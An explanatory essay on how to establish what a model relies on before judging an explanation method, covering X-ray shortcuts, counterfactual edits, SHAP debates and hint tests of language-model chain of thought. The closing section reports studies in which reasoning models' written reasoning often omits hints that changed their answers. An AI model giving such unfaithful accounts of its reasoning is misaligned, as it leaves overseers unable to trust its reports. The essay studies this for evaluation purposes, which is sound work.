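# How to establish what a model relies on before judging an explanation of it

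## What it means for a model to rely on a cue

An explanation method is a procedure for finding which parts of an input, or which components inside a neural network, produced a given output. People want such methods because machine-learning models learn their rules from data and store them as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. An explanation may be a heat map over an image, an analysis of a circuit inside the network, or a language model's own written account of its reasoning. Any of these can be wrong, and to find out how often, researchers need independent knowledge of what the model used.

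Chest X-rays show why it is hard to establish what a model relies on. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 on images pooled in the same way as for several published systems. The positive images came from an online collection built from journal figures and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore also separated positive images from negative ones. One such difference was the style of the laterality marker, the small label that shows which side of the body is which. The researchers' heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the predictions often highlighted this marker.

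A bright patch over the marker has at least two possible causes, so it does not establish that the classifier uses the marker. The network's output may depend on the marker, or the heat-map method may highlight any sharp white shape on a dark background, whatever the network does with it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that image explanations often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, gradient-based maps highlighted heart-monitor wiring and annotations on the film. The paper describes this as "possibly" a sign of shortcuts, which is about as strong a claim as a heat map alone can support.

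Using a second explanation method doesn't establish what a model relies on either, because the methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call the difficulty a paradox because judging an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, and people wanted the explanation because they lacked that knowledge. But to score a heat map at one spot, we only need to know whether the output depends on the marker, and we can establish that without using the heat map. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted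 odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. In this experiment the heat map is the *explainer*, the method under test. The marker swap is the *validator*, the procedure that establishes what the model relies on, against which the heat map is judged.

Even if the swap works, there is still a reason to use a heat map, because the swap only tests a cue that somebody thought to name. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Anyone who knows about the timestamp can compare predictions with and without it, but nobody can list every such artefact in advance. Explainers such as heat maps are supposed to find the unlisted ones, and testing them on known cues is a trial run for that.

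### A definition of reliance

A cue is a feature of the input that a model might use, such as the marker on an X-ray or a hinted answer in a prompt. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output on input *x*, for instance the predicted probability of disease. Choose a change *T* that alters the cue and leaves the rest of the input alone, and choose a set *D* of inputs. For every *x* in *D*, compute

Δ(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*).

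The model's reliance on the cue, relative to *T* and *D*, is this collection of differences. If they are all zero, the output doesn't depend on the cue under that change and on those inputs. Researchers can summarize the differences in one number by using the average absolute value of Δ or the share of inputs on which the decision flips. The plain average of Δ can be zero even when the model relies on the cue, for example if the probability rises by 0.3 on half the images and falls by 0.3 on the other half.

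To check a claim that a model relies on the marker, another researcher needs to know how the marker was changed, which inputs were tested and which output was measured. Covering the marker with a grey square also adds a shape that no training image contained, and the output may change for that reason. Replacing the marker with one from another hospital can give a different result. The choice of inputs matters because a classifier might use the marker only when the lungs look ambiguous. The choice of output matters too. If changing the marker lowers the probability of disease from 0.9 to 0.7, the probability depends on the marker, but a yes-or-no diagnosis with a cut-off at 0.5 stays the same.

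### Gradient maps, LIME and SHAP

Many explainers are feature attribution methods, which score each input feature by its importance to the output. Three appear often in the experiments that test them.

The gradient map is the oldest of these methods. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of the network's score for one class with respect to every pixel, which requires a single backward pass. A pixel is bright on the map if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot.

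LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) treats the model as a black box. It cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and makes many copies with random patches greyed out or random words dropped. It then runs the model on all the copies and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients are the scores for the patches or words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can't explain some behaviour, such as a classifier labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro", because it scores only the presence or absence of patches or words.

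SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, reveal the input's features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output. They average each feature's changes over every possible order of revealing to get its score, and the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

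The expected output in SHAP depends on how one fills in the features still hidden. One can draw values that fit the features already revealed, or draw them without regard to those features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that this choice can affect which features get credit. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. Body mass index got no credit when they filled in values without regard to the revealed features, but it got some when they drew values that fit, because it correlates with features the model uses.

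Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, because each needs a reference to compare with and a meaning for "absent". An explainer and a validator can therefore give conflicting results even when both work correctly. For example, suppose the score has levelled off once a marker is present. Slightly changing the marker's pixels then leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient map is dark there, but removing the whole marker might reverse the diagnosis.

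### Four substitutes for reliance

Measuring reliance takes an experiment on the model, and people often make do with something cheaper.

People most often substitute evidence that a cue predicts the label in the data for evidence that a model relies on the cue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (the chance that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5). This result depends only on the images' hospitals and labels, so it can't show whether a network trained on the images relies on the hospital.

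The trained network behaved as if it used the hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital system, where knowing the hospital is no help. This gap doesn't show which cue in the image the network used. Zech and colleagues published a heat map that highlighted a metal token in the corner of the image, but it came from a separate network trained to recognise the hospital, so it is weak evidence about the pneumonia classifier. Even the hospital-recognising network didn't need the token. In a sample of 100 images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. So a pneumonia classifier could rely heavily on the hospital without relying on the token at all.

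Another substitute for showing that a model relies on a cue is showing that people would use it. A heat map centred on the lungs reassures radiologists because they look there too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They hold that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject answer keys written by people, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and annotators mark what the model *should* have used.

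An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would be false about what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call the usual definition of faithfulness incompletely specified and show that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

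Researchers who look inside a network often train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A probe's success does not establish that the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of them only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one such network could still tell past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

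Much of that information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. In a further comparison, starting with random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy for this type of network from 82% to 61%. More generally, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

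The last substitute is the cue's presence in the training data, which is the most tempting of the four when the researcher put the cue there. A model trained on the timestamped X-rays could learn to use the timestamp, or it could ignore the timestamp and learn the medical signs that a doctor uses. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark, which paired pictures of dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Its designers had taken the background to be the correct explanation because their model scored well on backgrounds alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it scored well on the animals alone too. The benchmark would therefore have marked a heat map centred on the dog as wrong, even though it might have been correct.

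### Suppressor variables

An answer key drawn from the data can also go wrong in the other direction, by leaving out a feature the model needs. Such a feature, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, has no relation to the target on its own but improves the prediction. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is associated with high blood pressure but not with age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model needs the patient's age to subtract its effect.

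In their smallest example, the target is *Y*, and the two measured features are *X*₂, which is noise independent of *Y*, and *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂. The best linear model is *X*₁ + *X*₂, which recovers *Y* exactly with a weight of 1 on each feature. If *Y* = 1 and *X*₂ = 3, then *X*₁ = −2 and the model correctly outputs 1. Changing *X*₂ to 5 in the model's input while keeping *X*₁ at −2 raises the output to 3. By this test, the model relies on *X*₂ as much as on *X*₁, even though *X*₂ alone gives no information about *Y*.

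Some researchers would penalize an explainer for giving *X*₂ any importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposes that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the target, and recommends using this rule to build test data with known answers. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same definition. According to Haufe and colleagues, gradient maps, LIME and SHAP all fail by this rule because they can give suppressors a score above zero. The researchers have a good reason for wanting the rule, since people read a high score as information about the world. A doctor who saw "age" highlighted might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older people. A regulator could similarly misread a hiring model that gives weight to sex, when the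 model may be using sex only to remove its influence from some other measurement.

But that argument is about what users will infer. If we use the rule to determine what the model depends on, it gives the wrong result for *X*₂. Chen and colleagues take a position that seems sensible, that some people need explanations true to the model and others need explanations true to the data. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the decision of this bank's model. A biologist searching for genes behind a drug response cares little which of several correlated genes a particular model uses.

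The suppressor also shows why a definition of reliance has to specify how the cue changes. If *X*₂ had been different at its source, *X*₁ would have shifted to match and the output would have stayed at 1, so the model relies on *X*₂ under an edit to its input but not under a change in the world. The reverse is true of body mass index in the mortality model. Editing that column does nothing because the model never receives it, but if a person lost weight, their waist would probably shrink too, and the prediction would change.

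### Three questions about a trained model

Even with the data set aside, people who ask what a model "uses" may have any of three questions in mind.

A trained model relies on a cue if its outputs depend on that cue. To test this, the researcher changes the cue while leaving the network as it is, and checks whether the output changes.

A cue can affect the output by different internal routes. One network might detect the shape of the marker and raise its output score directly. Another might combine the marker with the scanner's texture into an internal signal for the hospital. The two could respond identically to every marker swap, so comparing their outputs would not distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of explanations rest on the unstated assumption that models which make the same predictions reach them by the same process. A researcher has to interfere with the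 network itself to learn about the route. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does so by removing a property from the activations and measuring the effect on the main task.

*What would a model do if it had been trained on other data?* A researcher might erase the marker from every image, train a new network and find its accuracy unchanged. That wouldn't show that the original network ignored the marker, because the new one may have learned to use some other trace of the hospital. Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem with two interchangeable features, and Cai and colleagues attribute some puzzling results of retraining experiments to the difference between what a model has learned and what its data contain. This may well be the most useful of the three questions for a hospital deciding how to collect its next set of images, but answering it is a poor way to judge a heat map of the network already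 in use.

A validator can score an explainer fairly only if both address the same question. For example, a marker swap can confirm that the marker has an influence, but it doesn't test a circuit analysis's claim that the influence passes through particular components.

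## Changing the cue and watching the output

The most direct validator is a *behavioural counterfactual*, which compares the model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in the cue. Examples include the marker swap on the COVID-19 X-rays and adding a hinted answer to a language model's prompt.

### Effects and flips

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, use names for the basic quantities that later work on text models has kept. Their cues are *concepts*, such as a restaurant review's verdict on the food, which can be positive, negative or missing. Let *x* be a review with one verdict on the food, and let *x*′ be the review that the same person would have written with a different verdict and everything else the same. The *individual causal concept effect* on a model *f* is

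ICaCE = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*),

which is the difference Δ(*x*) for a single input. (Strictly, the first term is an average over all the texts the person might have written in that case. In practice researchers use one.) The *causal concept effect*, or CaCE, is the mean of these differences over a set of reviews.

Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a review is favourable, with a cut-off at 0.5. An editor changes four reviews to criticise the food instead of praising it.

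| Review | Food praised | Food criticised | Effect | Decision flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | no |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | yes |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 | yes |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | no |

The average effect is −0.20, and half the decisions flip. The decision on review C flips after a small effect because the review started near the cut-off. The effect on review A is three times as large, but the decision stays the same.

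These numbers can serve as an answer key. Abraham and colleagues score an explainer by the average distance between the effect it predicts for each review and the effect they measure. An explainer that predicts −0.20 for every review gets the average exactly right but misses the individual reviews by 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20, an average error of 0.15. This error matters if the explainer is supposed to explain single predictions.

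### Checking reliance before testing the explainer

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much each network relied on a cue before testing explainers on that network, because a network may ignore a cue in its training data. Their networks estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. As the cue, the researchers added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, they put the tag on the pre-puberty images.

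Their *spurious score* starts from images that lack the cue and that the network does not assign to the cue's class, *j*. It is the probability that adding the cue moves the prediction to *j*:

score = P[ prediction on (*x* + cue) is *j*, given that the prediction on *x* is not *j* ].

If the model classifies 200 untagged X-rays as something other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 180 of them into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.90. The score is a flip rate that counts only flips into that class. The test is demanding because the tag has to outweigh the bones, much as texture has to outweigh shape in "cue-conflict" images.

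Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as non-reliant if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Networks that scored between those thresholds fit neither group, so the experiments don't show how well explainers handle moderate reliance.

The non-reliant networks test for false alarms, where a heat map highlights a tag that the network ignores. The researchers used an index of visual similarity to compare each heat map with an ideal one in which only the tag is bright. They treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. All four methods in the table use gradients. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals passing back through the network.

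| Similarity to a tag-only map | Hand X-rays, reliant | Hand X-rays, non-reliant | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, non-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the plain gradient map looked *more* like the tag-only map when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. Without the networks that ignored the tag for comparison, 0.71 would have seemed a fairly good result.

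None of the gradient methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background. The researchers also tried TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When they supplied the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist bones, the results for networks that relied on these cues and networks that didn't were too similar to tell apart.

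They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. They warned participants in half of the conditions about possible spurious cues. Unwarned participants gave the reliant network a median rating of 3 if they saw any of the explanations and 4 if they saw only the predictions. So the explanations made people somewhat warier, but not enough to reject the network. Unwarned participants who saw influential training images also gave the non-reliant network a median of 3, so their wariness was not a response to the cue. Only warned participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the reliant network, with a median of 2.

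Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain information that people can't see. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind of network an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, and guessing would score 0.5.

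Every explainer did better than guessing. On one of the two image sets, integrated-gradients maps gave scores between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the cue. On the other, the classifier was almost always right, scoring 0.99 to 1.00. It did nearly as well when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would have no visible sign to use.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier similarity measures. They created a perfect heat-map method and one that produced pure noise. On the measure for known cues, the perfect method scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. The noise had a divergence score of 0.51, which correctly showed that it carried no information.

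Their result is real but narrow. The classifier learned from labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which relied on the cue in question. An auditor who has a single network and doesn't know which cue to look for has no such training set. The two groups of networks also learned from different images, so the classifier may have detected some other effect of that difference. I would also need evidence from photographs or X-rays before expecting the near-perfect scores to carry over.

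### Where the second input comes from

A few lines of code can add a tag to an X-ray, but turning a complaint about the food in a restaurant review into praise requires rewriting the text. Comparing existing texts that have the cue with texts that lack it avoids this editing but fails, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. If negative reviews also tend to contain more typos, the comparison mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos, and more data won't separate them. The test needs matched pairs, which researchers have made in several ways.

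Abraham and colleagues asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of a real review (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the rest. In a simplified example, the rude waiter in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes friendly. The researchers started with 2,299 reviews and ended with 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended change. But the labels cover only the four aspects, so an edit could also change the tone or length without the labels showing it. Many edits also rewrote much of the text.

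A model can respond to a cue differently from the people whose ratings it learned to predict. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to predict star ratings. Changing the service from bad to good raised its prediction by 1.42 stars on average, but the same edits raised human ratings by only 0.98 stars. For food, the effects were close, at 1.90 stars for BERT and 1.84 for people. An answer key taken from the human ratings would have understated how much BERT relies on service.

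Most of the explainers did worse than a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of verdicts, runs the model on it, and takes the difference in outputs. The baseline is a rough version of the validator, which may be why it did well.

**Texts from a causal model.** Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits only approximate the text that would have existed if the facts had been different. For example, a restaurant reviewer who had met a friendly waiter might also have written more kindly about the lobster. So they built small artificial causal models in which the right answer follows from equations. Each concept depends on other concepts plus random noise, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turns the resulting values into a text. To make the texts more varied, GPT-4o also receives a template and a few facts about the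 writer.

In one of these worlds, nurses give interviews and a model predicts whether they will experience violence at work. The nurse's department is a number from 0 to 3, which the researchers get by rounding

0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise,

where gender is 1 for men and 0 for women. Take a male nurse whose race has the code 0 and whose noise term is 0.8. The sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. To make the counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, the template and the personal facts, set gender to 0, and recompute everything that depends on it. The sum is now 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the nurse moves to intensive care. GPT-4o then writes the new interview, with its random sampling turned off so that chance differences in wording don't creep in.

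The second interview therefore differs from the first in department as well as gender. A model that used only the department would still show an effect of gender. That effect correctly describes how the prediction would change had the nurse been a woman, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the words that reveal gender. An explainer that correctly answered the latter question would therefore receive a lower score here.

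The other two worlds involve diagnosing a disease from a forum post and screening personal statements from job applicants. Together the three data sets hold 3,247 pairs. Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. Because many of these methods give scores on an arbitrary scale, they added a measure called *order-faithfulness*, which checks whether a method ranks the effects of two concept changes in the same order as the measured effects. If the measured effects on a class are 0.3 and 0.1, scores of 6 and 2 are in the right order. A perfect method gets 1, and random ordering would get about 0.5.

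The best method, which scored 0.74, looks for existing texts that resemble the original but have the new concept value. It judges resemblance with a network trained on the same task. Asking a language model to write the counterfactual scored only 0.49, although earlier work had found this the best approach on Abraham and colleagues' reviews. Toker and colleagues think that benchmark favored the approach because language models edit text much as people do.

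The drop may also have occurred because the language model that wrote the counterfactuals did not have the equations, and so had no information about how far a change of gender should move a nurse between departments. Some of its errors may therefore be about the invented world rather than the model under study. The texts are also imperfect, since human checkers could find or infer only 84.7% of the intended concept values in the personal statements, compared with 97.9% and 100% in the other two sets.

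The same pairs directly measure how sensitive the models are. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they had not trained on the task, were less sensitive to race, gender and age than the other models, and they suspect safety training is the cause. Their figures show a large exception in the nurse interviews, where GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race.

Having a language model rewrite real texts is much cheaper, but the rewriter tends to change more than the cue. Reber and colleagues studied this with reward models, which score a language model's responses and help steer its training. They took film reviews that started with a vowel, put typos into 30% of the words, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel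 appeared to lower its score by 2 points.

Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites with each other. Let *y* be a response that has the cue, *y*₁ the rewrite without it, and *y*₂ a rewrite of *y*₁ that puts the cue back. The estimates from one rewrite and from two are

single: *R*(*y*) − *R*(*y*₁) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

double: *R*(*y*₂) − *R*(*y*₁) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0,

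where *R* is the reward. Both rewrites are free of typos, so the typos no longer affect the comparison. As the researchers raised the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from zero and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that this works on average needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o adds a sentence when it makes a text more cheerful but not when it makes one gloomier, the extra length won't cancel. The side effects must also add to the reward separately from the cue. A reward model that responded to the cue only in messy text would break this assumption, because both rewrites are tidy. Since the cancellation happens on average, the method is better for checking claims about a whole set of responses than for checking an explanation of one.

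The correction can change conclusions about real systems. Using double rewrites, Reber and colleagues found that length affects several leading reward models much less than simple comparisons of long and short responses suggest. They suggest that the bias towards long responses that people often attribute to reward models may be mainly an artefact of those simple comparisons.

### Impossible inputs

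Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone can create an input that could never occur, such as a medical record with a very large waist and a very low body mass index. Researchers who use Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores behind SHAP, disagree about whether explanations should use a model's outputs for such inputs. Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls it a source of controversy.

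In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the model side by separating a person's real attributes from the inputs to the algorithm. The inputs cause the output, however the real attributes affect one another. So to find the effect of one input, we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, ignoring any correlation with the one we set. They also argue that a feature the model never uses should get a score of zero.

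Their example has two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model is *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. Its average output is ½, and its output for the input (1, 1) is 1, which leaves ½ to divide between the features. Suppose we fill in hidden features with values that fit the revealed ones. Revealing *x*₂ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because *x*₁ must then be 1 as well. Revealing *x*₂ after *x*₁ adds nothing. The score for *x*₂ is the average of ½ and 0, which is ¼, so it gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. If we instead fill in *x*₁ without regard to *x*₂, revealing *x*₂ never changes the expected output and its score is 0.

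The data side objects that the second calculation runs the model on "impossible data points", an objection Chen and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues. This is true even in this small example, which uses the input (0, 1), though it never occurs. But that makes the calculation wrong only if the model's outputs on such inputs are arbitrary, or if an explanation should cover only inputs the model will meet. Arbitrary outputs are a serious worry with neural networks, because training did nothing to constrain their outputs on such inputs. They are less of a worry with a linear model, whose coefficients fix its output everywhere. Whether an explanation should stick to realistic inputs depends on what people want to know.

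Finding out which feature a model uses sometimes requires unrealistic inputs. Another model, *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₂, gives the same output as *f* on every input that can occur, and the scores that respect the correlation are ¼ for each feature in both models. Querying both models on (1, 0) distinguishes them, because *f* outputs 1 and *g* outputs 0. Computing the correlated scores more carefully would not reveal this difference. Janzing and colleagues state as a lemma that a non-zero score of this kind does not imply that the model depends on the feature.

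So the model side has the better case when the aim is an answer key for a particular model. The objection is still a good reason to make the change as realistic as possible. An effect that appears only on impossible inputs shows that the model depends on the feature for those inputs, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

The two experiments by Chen and colleagues support the two sides unequally. For the model side, they trained a linear model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by scores that ignore correlations than by scores that account for them. But in a linear model, a score that ignores correlations equals the change in output when the feature is set to its average, so ranking by it was bound to produce the faster fall.

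To test explanations of the data, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. When the model was sparse, scores that account for correlations found more of the 40 than scores that ignore them, because a sparse model tends to pick a single gene from a correlated group. The researchers got similar results with the scores that ignore correlations by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the scores that account for correlations took six hours.

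The data side has a stronger argument when it comes to proxies. A bank can remove race from its data and still have a model that uses features correlated with race. Editing the race column can't reveal this, because the column no longer exists. Scores that respect correlations can flag the problem, but they also give credit to features that merely share a cause with something the model uses. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a compromise in which a feature gets credit for the changes it would cause in other features, but not for a correlation that comes from a common cause. This requires knowing what causes what, and Toker and colleagues could be sure of that only because they wrote the equations themselves.

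### Named cues and null results

A direct test works only for a cue that somebody has named. The explainers in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments had a similar limitation, because they worked best when the user already suspected the tag. When the user already suspects a cue, a direct test is usually the better way to confirm it.

When the output does change, the researcher still has to rule out that any edit of that size to the input would have had the same effect. Swapping random patches served this purpose in the X-ray study. A language model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher also needs to know how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

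If changing the cue never changes the output, the sample size limits what a researcher can conclude. Suppose a researcher tests 300 independently chosen inputs and sees no flips. If the true flip rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence against a flip rate above 1%, but a model that uses the cue on one input in a thousand would probably also show no flips.

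A larger sample doesn't reveal the effect of changes that nobody tried. A network that ignores a small tag in the corner might respond to a larger one, and removing a cue can have a different effect from adding it. Reber and colleagues found that an attribute's effect could differ substantially between responses that had it and responses that lacked it. Other cues may carry the same information, as they did for the network that recognised hospitals from chest X-rays.

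## Hints given to language models that explain themselves

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. People read it as an account of how the model reached its answer, so the model is also the explainer. To check this account, researchers usually add a hint to the prompt as the cue.

### The hint test

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to prompts that favoured one option, such as a suggested answer, and found that these features swayed models without appearing in the written reasoning. In the version used by Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the test has four steps:

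1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and ask again with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the question only if the model now gives the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning from the hinted run mentions the hint's influence.

The score is the share of kept cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint. The first three steps are the validator, because the switch is supposed to establish that the model relied on the hint, and only the fourth step is a test of the explanation.

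Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test with six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

### Switches that happen by chance

A single switch to the hinted option is weak evidence that the hint changed the answer, because a model that samples its words at random may switch without any hint. Researchers often turn this randomness off, but when two options are nearly tied, adding any sentence could still change the answer. If the model picks the hinted option for either reason, its reasoning correctly omits the hint, but the test marks it as unfaithful.

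Yanda Chen and colleagues adjust the score for this. As Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) restate the correction in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, it is

score = min(*m* / α, 1),

where *m* is the share of switches with a mention, and α is a factor between 0 and 1 that allows for switches by chance. To see why dividing helps, suppose α is the share of switches that the hint really caused, and that reasoning never credits the hint after a chance switch. Then *m*/α is the mention rate among the real switches.

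One way to estimate α is to count switches to options that the hint didn't name. Suppose a model's first answer was not the hinted one on 1,000 four-option questions. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 80. If chance switches spread evenly, each option gets about 40, so about 40 of the 200 switches to the hinted option are chance and α is 0.8. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of the 200, dividing by α raises the score from 0.30 to 0.375.

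This estimate is rough because chance moves tend to go to plausible options, and a strong hint may attract answers that would otherwise have moved to one of the other two options. The correction also applies only to the average, so it can't show which 40 explanations were judged unfairly.

Repeated sampling gives better evidence about each question. Suppose a model answers B on 30% of runs without the hint and on 40% with it. A single pair of runs shows a switch to B with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If the hint had no effect, the probability would still be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, three quarters as high. With 500 runs of each prompt, the researcher can measure the 10-point rise directly, with a standard error of about 3 points. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is nearly 7 points, and a 10-point rise could easily be due to chance.

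Another remedy is to remove the answer options. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. Without options to choose from, the model is much less likely to give that particular wrong answer by chance.

### Hints that reinforce an answer

Keeping only the cases where the model switches its answer also excludes every case in which it already favoured the hinted answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, show how much this can leave out. They gave three small models exam questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain option was correct. They used 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer for each model, and ran every prompt with and without the hint, 500 times for two models and 200 times for the third.

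They measured the effect in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the hinted answer. On average, the hint added about the same amount to the log-odds whether *p* started at 0.1, 0.9 or anywhere between, although the amount varied a lot from question to question. The relative probabilities of the other options hardly changed.

The table shows the effect a shift of 1 would have. The last two columns give the probability that a single pair of runs counts as a switch.

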